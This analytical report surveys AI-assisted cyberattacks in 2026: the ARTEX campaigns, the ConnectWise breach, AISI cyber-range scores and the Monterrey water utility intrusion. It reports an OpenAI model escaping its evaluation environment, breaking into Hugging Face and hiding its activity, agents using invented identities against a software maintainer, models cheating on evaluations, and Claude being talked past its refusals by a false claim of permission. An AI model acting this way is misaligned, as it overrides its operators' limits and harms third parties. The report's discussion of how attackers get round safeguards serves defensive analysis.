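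Neither agency has said what the attackers reached. The bureau named no victims and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The bureau also counts government and law enforcement among the critical infrastructure sectors, so an incident in that category may have involved a police department's email and no physical equipment. Officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX against an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Department of Agriculture, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026). No US agency has officially confirmed this.

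### The 2,250 ConnectWise customers

Reports differ on the size of an ARTEX incident involving ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that run IT for smaller companies. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, and each customer gives it broad standing access to do so. In October 2026 attackers obtained a credential belonging to the service. That credential worked in the account, or tenant, of every organisation that had approved the service, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

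An early text of the FBI alert says that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Later reports of the alert, such as NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, describe attempted sign-ins, and Microsoft's own post also described attempts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* notes that the news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" the tenants. The figure therefore counts the customers whose accounts the attackers tried to enter.

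Nobody has published how many tenants the attackers entered. The security company Huntress first confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. It later found almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address, including more than 300 where the attackers signed in successfully. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean anyone read or copied data.

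AI's share of the work is also unclear. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, stealing the credential was the decisive step, but how the attackers did it is uncertain. Huntress saw sign-ins a few seconds apart in a fixed order and took this as a sign of a script working through a list, which needs no AI. Microsoft says ARTEX agents sped up the reconnaissance and the abuse of stolen credentials. The same group's automated password guessing made more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed.

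Most of the sign-ins that Huntress first confirmed took place within two and a half hours on the morning of 15 October. Huntress raised the alarm the next day. ConnectWise then cancelled the credential and switched off the backup service, so customers could not restore their data until it came back. An infrastructure company may face the same choice, and shutting down a system as a precaution can cause the outage the company was trying to prevent.

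### Any victim, or one particular victim

By the Cairn figures, 100 of 1,200 attempts succeeded, or about 8%. The $5,000 total comes to about $4 a site. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each breach costs *c/p* on average, which here is about $50.

This is an excellent rate for a thief who will take any victim. Even if defenders cut it to 1%, each breach would cost the attacker only about $420. Other campaigns succeeded less often but were probably still worth running. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or roughly 4%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarises an earlier case, from May 2026, in which a single command sent an agent against about 460 targets.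 Most of its attempts failed, and investigators confirmed results on 14 systems, about 3%.

At these odds, an attacker who makes one attempt on a named company fails 11 times out of 12. Trying again would probably not help much, because the agents could already spend about a day on a site and try many routes. The 8% success rate therefore probably means that one site in 12 had a weakness the agents could find and the other 11 did not, so repeated attempts on those 11 would keep failing for the same reason. A better model or a newly discovered flaw would change the odds. If each attempt instead had an independent one-in-12 chance, 27 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success and would cost a little over $110.

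Repeated attempts are also more likely to be detected when they all target one defender. In the Cairn campaign, 1,200 owners each faced one attempt, and a failure at one shop did not warn the next. If each attempt on a single company had a 10% chance of alerting its staff, 27 attempts would have a 94% chance of alerting them.

An attacker who needs to hit several particular companies at the same time faces even worse odds. At these rates, an attacker would manage to hit three named distribution companies on one afternoon, as happened in Ukraine in 2015, about once in 1,700 tries.

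The ConnectWise attackers had the same problem. Their stolen credential opened hundreds of accounts, but iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* reports that Huntress also saw a separate wave of attempts on 16 tenants, apparently chosen for their work in policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. These attempts failed because most of the 16 did not use ConnectWise.

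Agents can try every system that a large company has on the internet. If a utility had 30 such systems, each with an independent 8% chance of being broken into, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 92%. The systems would not be fully independent, because they share staff and rules, but a utility would still be unwise to count on keeping agents out of all of them. The 8% does not account for the work that follows a break-in. Breaking into SharkNinja's product support site counted as a success in the Cairn campaign. After an equivalent break-in at a power company, the attacker would still have to find a route to the control centre, and the published figures do not include a success rate for that step.

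### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, without being told to. According to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, the model was looking for the answers to its exercise and tried to hide its activity. The incident belongs to the fourth level of AI involvement.

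Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews what the two companies disclosed. The agent reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service, where it stole credentials and moved from one system to another. It directed its operation through public internet services and many short-lived computing environments. Siddik treats these facts as preliminary because they come from the organisations involved. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, and Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks* notes that most of them failed.

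The reliability barrier's formula, *pⁿ*, assumes that one mistake ends the attack. On an ordinary company network, most mistakes have no consequences for the agent, so it can fail thousands of times and still get through. On a control network, even a search for devices can do damage. An agent that worked like the one at Hugging Face might cause some disruption to a control network by accident, but it would be unlikely to get 17,600 actions to carry out a planned disruption.

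The case also makes the 8% less reassuring. Unlike the Cairn hacker's agents, the OpenAI model targeted a specific organisation and got in. But it had advantages that most criminals lack. OpenAI was testing the limits of the model and had switched off the request filters used in its public products. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that hundreds of agents took part. Hugging Face is also a technology company with a large public platform, and the model could look for what it needed without learning about any machinery.

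OpenAI called the agents' behaviour "unexpected". Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and California sued it. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered real organisations' systems, during exercises that the models had been told were offline simulations. In one exercise, according to Outpost24, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found an application it could break into. HuffPost Greece reports that an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare database during an internal evaluation, and calls this the first known case of an AI hacking a government network.

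### Providers' safeguards and how attackers avoid them

Providers of commercial AI models try to stop attackers by training the models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests automatically, and closing the accounts of users they catch. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reports that Anthropic banned accounts and launched a screening tool after a hacker used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies in 2025.

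Refusal is the weaker of these measures, because people who test networks with the owner's permission make the same requests as attackers. The espionage hackers of 2025 exploited this by claiming to be testers, and the attacker OALABS studied got past most of the guardrails easily. Russian-speaking hackers used a coding assistant, Cursor, in break-ins at a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Curtis Simpson of Gambit Security, which investigated the break-ins, expects "a cat-and-mouse game" between providers and attackers.

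Monitoring by AI providers has worked better. Anthropic could see the espionage campaign across all 30 targets, which no single victim could, because the campaign ran on Anthropic's own service. This detection barrier doesn't depend on the victim, but it exists only while the attacker uses a provider that monitors its service.

The FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models suit attackers because they are cheap and capable enough, and they showed no visible guardrails when the user described the work as security testing. Price matters a great deal when an attacker expects 11 of every 12 attempts to fail. If the Cairn hacker had used a model that cost ten times as much and succeeded no more often, each breach would have cost $500. Losing an account is also a minor setback, because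 ARTEX lets the user switch to another model.

Some attackers avoid AI providers by running models themselves, so there is no account for a provider to close. In August 2026 the intelligence company Flashpoint reported that criminals were running custom models with the safeguards removed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Open-weight models make this possible, though they are less capable than the best commercial ones.

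Other attackers steal access to the commercial models. Between early October and early November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents, probably ARTEX, searching for the keys that customers use to pay for commercial AI. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that the attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. Google's researchers found sellers offering such access on Russian- and Chinese-language markets. This trade suggests that attackers still find the better models worth having, and that safeguards and prices keep at least some of them from signing up themselves.

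Safeguards can also hinder the victim of an attack. Siddik writes that commercial models blocked Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the intrusion because their filters could not distinguish an investigator studying real attack code from an attacker trying to use it. The same could happen to a utility that planned to rely on these models during an attack.

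## Laboratory tests of AI agents on simulated company and industrial networks

The Cairn campaign's figures don't extend past the first break-in, and victims rarely publish enough to show how often an agent could then take over the rest of the network. Laboratories can measure this because they build the networks themselves and can attack them as often as they like.

Most of the public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. It runs AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks safely. As of March 2026, no model had taken over AISI's simulated company network, but in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 8 of 10 attempts. On a second range, built around an industrial control system, a model first succeeded in May 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts.

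### How the ranges work

AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text on a vulnerable server. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), written while AISI was building a replacement, explains that these challenges are easy to mark but unrealistic. Most consist of a few Linux machines that can all see one another, so an agent can survey the whole network in moments. They have few dead ends and little of the tedious exploration that takes up much of a real intrusion. AISI wanted simulated networks, called cyber ranges, with several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues that an agent has to carry from one machine to another, such as a document that describes machines elsewhere. An outside security company designed and built the ranges with AISI, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

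The company range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first survey to control of the whole network. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete it, and later raised this to roughly 20. The agent starts with access to the network because, Ghanem said, attackers have many ways to get that far and AISI wanted to know what an agent could do next. AISI counts the steps that the agent completes and marks nine milestones, the last of which is full takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

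Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on a control system. Some steps take place on ordinary IT, so an agent can fail before it gets near any industrial equipment. Ghanem said a range of this kind might emulate a PLC so that the testers could see whether the agent had affected it.

Each model normally gets 10 attempts at a range, with up to 100 million tokens for each. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and they determine what an attempt costs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models.

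### Results since March 2026

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reproduces its findings. According to the findings quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, Opus 5 performed about as well on the range The Last Ones as two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, and that the other two were similarly capable.

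In the same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a comparison with AISI in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 took over the network once in 10 attempts, while the most capable US models did so 6 and 7 times. The table lists the results on The Last Ones, newest first.

| Published | Model | Full takeovers | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
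| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | — |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models in the UK–US comparison | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | None | 11 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | — |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | — |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |

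AISI published the first study in the series in March 2026, testing seven models on both ranges. The best single attempt at The Last Ones reached 22 of the 32 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

A month later Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, as many as the best attempt in March, and became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did not finish Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, this does not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the IT sections. It failed at the access barrier, so its ability to attack the control system itself went largely untested.

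AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the previous version's score, and achieved the first completions of Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. These gains came in about a month.

Ten attempts are a small sample. At 95% confidence, three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and eight in 10 with a rate between about 44% and 97%. The difference between Opus 5's eight successes and Mythos Preview's six may therefore be due to chance. The rise from no takeovers in March to more than half of all attempts for several models in July is too large to be chance.

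The strongest models of the autumn have no published score on these ranges. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no later range result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, lists four tests of cyber capability, all about finding or exploiting software flaws rather than crossing a network. It reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of them, so Mythos 5.1 would probably score at least as high as Opus 5 on The Last Ones.

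The closest substitute is a set of tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for their developers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers OpenAI's September model. One suite consists of multi-stage attacks in which the agent must plan, adapt and recover from failures. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, against 27% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the 10 scenarios at least once.

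### What the scores imply about each step

The formula *pⁿ*, for getting through *n* independent steps, can also be used to estimate the success rate per step from AISI's scores. On The Last Ones, six successes in 10 over 32 steps imply that the agent got through each step about 98.4% of the time, since 0.984³² is about 0.6. On Cooling Tower, three successes in 10 over seven steps imply only about 84%. On these figures, a step on Cooling Tower was about 10 times as likely to end the attack as a step on The Last Ones. Part of the gap may be an artefact of how the designers counted steps, because each of the seven steps may contain more work than each of the 32.

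Small improvements in an agent's success rate per step greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's first score of 3 in 10 implies a success rate of 96.3% per step, and Opus 5's 8 in 10 implies 99.3%. An attack of 100 such steps would succeed about 2% of the time at the lower rate and about half the time at the higher one.

The steps are not really independent or equally hard. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over 10 attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have stopped at about step 18 on average. If the steps were equally hard, they would have stopped at about step 12. The agent handled the early part of the attack more reliably than the formula predicts, then got stuck later. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling. AISI notes that the scores alone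 cannot show whether a stalled agent lacks the skill for that particular step or is unable to keep a long plan going.

The 98.4% is also the chance that the agent eventually gets past a step, so it doesn't show how many tries fail along the way. An agent whose tries each work only half the time would reach that rate if it made up to six of them. In a 32-step attack, a successful run would then include about 29 failed tries. On the range, these only use up tokens. If each one had a 2% chance on a real network of alerting someone who stopped the attack, the success rate would fall from 60% to about a third. At 5%, it would be about one in seven. These detection figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones, but they show how a moderately alert defender could sharply reduce the agent's success rate.

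The same problem applies to whole attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, give a 97% chance of at least one success. Repetition should help more here than it would have helped the Cairn hacker, whose failures probably came mostly from sites with no weakness to find. AISI's 10 attempts were all on the same network, which certainly had a way through, so success depended on the agent's choices.

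However, each failure can expose the attacker. If each failed attempt had a 20% chance of leading the owner to shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success within 10 tries would drop from 97% to 68%. With a 50% chance, it would drop to 46%. If every failure led to a shutout, the attacker would get only one try and succeed 30% of the time. The attackers at the large Polish heat plant got a second try with their wiper, but it failed too.

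Splitting the token budget into many short attempts does not help. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On that evidence, none of ten 10-million-token attempts would finish, though together they would use as much computing as one 100-million-token attempt. The agent needs one long run in which it can explore, notice its mistakes and fix them. On a real network, a long run also gives defenders more time to notice the agent.

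### What the ranges leave out

AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. For this reason, it wrote in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. According to the security company NeuralTrust, AISI gave the same warning about the Opus 5 result in July. AISI plans ranges with monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and staff or systems that respond in real time, partly because undefended networks are becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

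Ghanem said in 2025 that an agent's ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check. Irregular tests this separately, and it is the one area where GPT-6 Astra barely improved. The model passed 52% of the evasion tests, against 51% for its predecessor, but scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on exploiting software flaws. Detection therefore looks like a more durable barrier than unreliability, at least on Irregular's limited set of tests.

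The ranges are also built so that an attack is possible. CAISI points out that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. A real network may not have one. If SharkNinja's product support site really stood alone, the Cairn agents could not have reached the company's main systems from it, however skilled they were. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the Cairn success rate of 8% by a range score of 60% and conclude that an agent could take over about one company in 20.

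In one of Irregular's test suites, the agent attacks current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but none in the hardest category. Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI makes a stronger claim in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, writing that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both accounts can be true if many "well-protected" systems are not fully hardened. Much of the equipment in a substation would be neither well-protected nor fully hardened.

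Nobody works at the simulated company, so an agent cannot trick an employee into giving up a password. Ghanem confirmed in 2025 that AISI did not evaluate this. An incident in July 2026 suggests that this omission makes agents look weaker than they are. During a cyber evaluation with internet access, AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real organisations and people. AISI catalogued 19 cases in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to onyxdigital. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to approve malicious code.

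For infrastructure, the largest omission is real equipment. An emulated PLC can show whether an agent changed a setting, but it does not wear out, and it is unlikely to malfunction when an agent scans the network carelessly, as some old controllers do. It is also one device in one small simulation. The agent does not have to learn how a particular turbine behaves when its water supply stops, or how the operators will respond. Cooling Tower therefore tests access and reliability much more than context knowledge.

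Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, aiming to find weaknesses before attackers could. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that using Claude made this work far faster. Because experts ran the exercise with AI's help, it is only weak evidence of what an agent would do there alone.

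A range test also ends when the agent completes the last step. No crew reloads the controllers from backup, as the staff of the smaller Polish heat plant did, and the agent attacks only one site. An attacker with an independent 30% chance at each of three sites would succeed at all three less than 3% of the time. The attacker could improve those odds by preparing each site in advance and waiting, as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015, but would then have to stay hidden in all three.

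Other features of the tests make the scores too low. Performance was still rising when agents reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a determined attacker could pay for more. AISI ran the agents with fairly simple software and made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Its testers also did not step in when an agent got stuck, as an attacker could. However, some scores may be too high, because an agent can score by finding a way round an exercise without performing the attack. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

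Some of the results have already carried over to real networks. Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' systems during exercises in 2026 by using weak passwords, pages that required no login and other simple weaknesses. Anthropic said they had not exploited any complex flaw. Onyxdigital argues that these organisations were exactly the small, weakly secured targets that AISI had said the models could attack. OpenAI agents also entered Hugging Face, which shows that agents can get into larger organisations too.

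Many infrastructure networks are small and weakly protected. An agent as capable as Opus 5 could probably have done much of what the attackers did at the smaller Polish heat plant. The networks AISI has used in its tests are much less like a national transmission company with separate accounts, monitored boundaries and round-the-clock staff than they are like these small networks.

These tests also measure the models rather than the products the public can buy. To see the most the US companies' models could do, CAISI and AISI switched off their safeguards before testing. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its single takeover of The Last Ones therefore matters, because its developer, Moonshot, had announced that anyone would be able to download the model.

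### Planning attacks on water and power sites

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published a test in which it gave 10 AI models information about industrial systems, including water treatment and electricity distribution, and had them find weaknesses and plan attacks. Three leading commercial models produced workable attack plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The best non-American open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models.

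The study's 16,980 tests comprised 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. If Frenos divided the plans evenly, each model made about 250 attempts, far more than AISI's 10 attempts at a range. That sample is large enough to show a real difference between the models, but Frenos never tried the plans on a real target, so the study cannot establish whether they would have worked.

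Frenos reported that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker had not obtained. A plan that starts with an engineer's account on the control network skips the access barrier, which took the attackers in Ukraine months to get past. A missing step is worse in an attack than in most other work, because later steps usually depend on it. A plan with either error can still look convincing to a reader who does not know the site.

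A plan also depends on assumptions about the site, any of which can be wrong. If it depends on 15 assumptions and each is independently 95% likely to be right, all 15 are right only 46% of the time. An agent on a simulated network can discover a wrong assumption when a login fails and try another way, but someone writing a plan in advance gets no such feedback. AISI's study of computing budgets suggests that this feedback matters a great deal, because extra effort helped agents most where they could check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback was weak or absent.

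Past attackers made mistakes in execution that a sound plan would not have prevented, such as Sandworm's faulty tool against the relays in 2016 and the wrong port at the smaller Polish heat plant. Frenos's 90% figure does not measure execution. The nearest published measure is Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range with no defenders.

The study does bear on the context-knowledge barrier, because the best models could evidently turn documents about a plant into a sensible plan of what to attack and in what order. Making such a plan used to require industrial experience. This could help an attacker who has stolen a utility's drawings but does not understand them.

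The commercial models produced far more workable plans than the open-weight models, even though commercial models normally have more safeguards. A difference in skill is probably a better explanation than gaps in safeguards, which is how Yeni Şafak's report interprets the result. It also matches the results on The Last Ones, where the best US models did much better than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If Frenos left the commercial models' safeguards on, they did little to stop the planning, perhaps because such requests resemble a utility's own security review.

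Frenos sells cybersecurity services and recommended stronger network separation and stricter remote access in the same announcement, so it had a commercial interest in reporting a high figure. But it stressed that it had not shown that AI could choose targets or carry out an attack without human direction. Its test gave the models the information they needed about a site, whereas a real attacker has to find the industrial equipment first. A model did this on a Mexican water utility's network in January 2026, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Cybersecurity firm Dragos finds AI models helped attackers map Mexican*.

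## The attempt on the Monterrey water utility, January 2026

A water utility has the same boundary between IT and OT as a power company, but its OT controls pumps and valves instead of breakers. In January 2026 an attacker using commercial AI models got into the office network of the utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in northern Mexico. The attacker then tried to reach the control systems but got no further than a login page.

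The Monterrey case is the best-documented AI-assisted attempt to cross this boundary. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a survey by the Russian security company's industrial team, describes it as the first documented attempt by AI to reach OT. The security start-up Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine those that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the company's analysts examined more than 350 items, most of them scripts written by AI.

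### The wider campaign

The campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, dates the preparation to November, when the attacker set up the project and wrote prompts. Gambit counts nine victims, including the federal tax authority, Mexico City's civil registry, several state governments and the utility. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility.

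By Gambit's count, the attacker took 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records. The tax authority and the national electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, so the totals are disputed. The attacker's files are better evidence of the attempted attacks than of the amount of data stolen.

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude warned the user about malicious intent early on but eventually complied. The attacker had claimed to have permission to hunt for bugs. At the tax authority, the attacker could run commands on a live government server about 40 minutes after Claude first refused.

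Claude did most of the hands-on work. Over 34 sessions, the attacker typed 1,088 prompts and Claude carried out 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. Claude Code generated about three-quarters of the commands that ran remotely on victims' machines. A custom program sent data from 305 of the tax authority's servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which analyzed it and returned 2,597 reports in a fixed format.

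Gambit and OpenAI describe those reports differently. Curtis Simpson of Gambit said they included ready-to-use plans that named the internal targets to attack next and the credentials to use, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen material, which defenders also do, and had carried out the attack with other companies' models. The two descriptions overlap, because a good summary of a server's passwords and connections contains most of what an attack plan needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both banned the accounts.

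### Inside the utility's network

According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), the attacker broke into several of the campaign's victims by hand, so AI's role in the initial break-ins varied. Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it. The main tool was a 17,000-line Python program that Claude wrote, named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR", and kept revising as parts of it failed. All of its methods were already public. A second program, for controlling machines after a break-in, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

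During this survey, Claude found a server hosting an industrial gateway, software that collects data from control systems and passes it to the office side. The gateway also had a web page, reachable from inside the company, for monitoring and controlling equipment. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for control systems. Claude identified the server, classed it as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. This happened within hours of the attacker getting into the office network.

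The page required a single password. Claude identified guessing it as the most promising way in, read the supplier's documentation, and compiled lists combining factory passwords with others connected to the utility. Two rounds of automated attempts failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached a control system or seen any of the plant's operations.

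The attacker stole about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids, a modest amount by the campaign's standards. Dragos calls the breach of the office network significant, while Gambit, as summarised by SOCRadar, puts more emphasis on how well the network withstood the attack. The attacker tried several ways of spreading from machine to machine but made little progress, because the utility had patched and maintained its systems and handled passwords carefully. Both accounts can be true, since the attacker had enough access to survey the network and find the gateway but far less control than at the tax authority.

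### What the person did and what the models did

| Step | The person | The models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Picked Mexican public bodies and prepared the project | No known part |
| Surveying the utility's network | Asked for a broad intelligence sweep | Claude wrote and ran the tools; GPT processed the collected data |
| Picking out the gateway | Did not mention control systems | Claude identified it and ranked it as a priority |
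| Trying to log in | Told Claude to attack it | Claude chose the method, built the password lists and ran both rounds |
| Giving up | Turned back to data theft | No known part |

Accounts of the fourth step differ slightly. SecurityWeek reports that Claude researched the passwords and directed the attempts independently, while Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) mentions an instruction to attack. The attacker averaged 32 prompts a session, so they were probably following closely enough to approve the attempt in some form.

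That puts the case at the second of the four levels of AI involvement, because a person was still deciding what to do next. The Cairn hacker, whose case is at the third level, gave the AI far less direction. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, likewise describes such attacks as "not yet autonomous".

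Claude's unprompted recommendation doesn't raise the attack's level, because the attacker was free to ignore it. It was also less spontaneous than it may sound, since the attacker had asked for a sweep of the network, and ranking the findings by value is a normal part of that job. If the attacker had left Claude running with a standing instruction to pursue whatever looked most valuable, Claude would have decided what to pursue, and the attack would have belonged at the third level. By October, attackers were using Cairn and ARTEX in roughly that way.

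### How far each barrier was tested

The context-knowledge barrier failed at its first stage. Someone who has only ever stolen databases may see a gateway in a list of servers and pass over it. Claude identified the gateway as a product that connects to industrial equipment, and recognized that such equipment matters at a water utility. This information was not secret. The people who broke into the large Polish heat plant in 2025 did something similar by focusing on machines with "scada" in their names, but in Monterrey no human attacker needed to know what to look for.

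Dragos points out that far more attackers work on IT than on operational technology (OT). If a model alerts each of them to nearby control systems, more of them will try to break in, and some will have no particular plan for what to do once inside.

The access barrier at Monterrey held, but it depended on a password. The login page for the connection between the control systems and the offices was open to an intruder on the office side, so segmentation did not keep the attacker away from it. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 got past the equivalent point with stolen credentials. The Monterrey attacker never found the right password. The utility's precautions elsewhere in its network probably helped, since an intruder who cannot spread has fewer places to look for one.

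Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* reports that researchers discovered the campaign only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. There is no public sign that the utility noticed the login attempts at the time, although a long run of failed passwords is relatively easy to notice. The attacker left because the attempts were not working, and nobody has reported that a defender forced the attacker to stop.

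The attempt did not test whether Claude understood the physical process. Had the password worked, the next questions would have been which pumps fill which tanks, how long the stored water lasts, what the safety systems would block, and how quickly staff would switch to manual operation. In a 2026 attack on an Israeli food producer, sending the commands was easy, but the intruder also had to know which settings would destroy the machinery. Help Net Security reports that the intruder changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide entered the refrigeration compressors and destroyed them, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

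The same article draws a bolder lesson from Monterrey that is only half convincing. It argues that attacks on machinery have been rare because few attackers could recognise a gateway and explain its importance, and that a model can now supply that ability. It contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water and desalination plants, which deleted itself because of a coding error, and says that its developers could not identify such targets themselves. But ZionSiphon's developers already knew that they wanted to attack water plants. Besides the coding error, the function meant to raise the chlorine only added some text to a settings file, and the code for communicating with industrial equipment was incomplete. These problems concern the last step of an attack, while Monterrey is evidence about an early one.

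Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, goes further, telling Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of OT. This evidence suggests only that they no longer need it to find the gateway.

### Dragos's two conclusions

The first of two conclusions Dragos drew in May 2026 was the reassuring one that current models do not give attackers new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that its investigators had not seen autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure. The attackers at Monterrey used familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses.

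The conclusion is well supported as a description of what this attacker did, but weaker as a claim about what models can do. The attack ended at the login page, before Claude needed any industrial capability, so it doesn't show how the model would have handled a pump controller. The conclusion is also dated. The attacker used models available in January, about four months before AISI reported that a model had completed its simulated industrial attack for the first time. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported on tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs of a kind that water utilities use.

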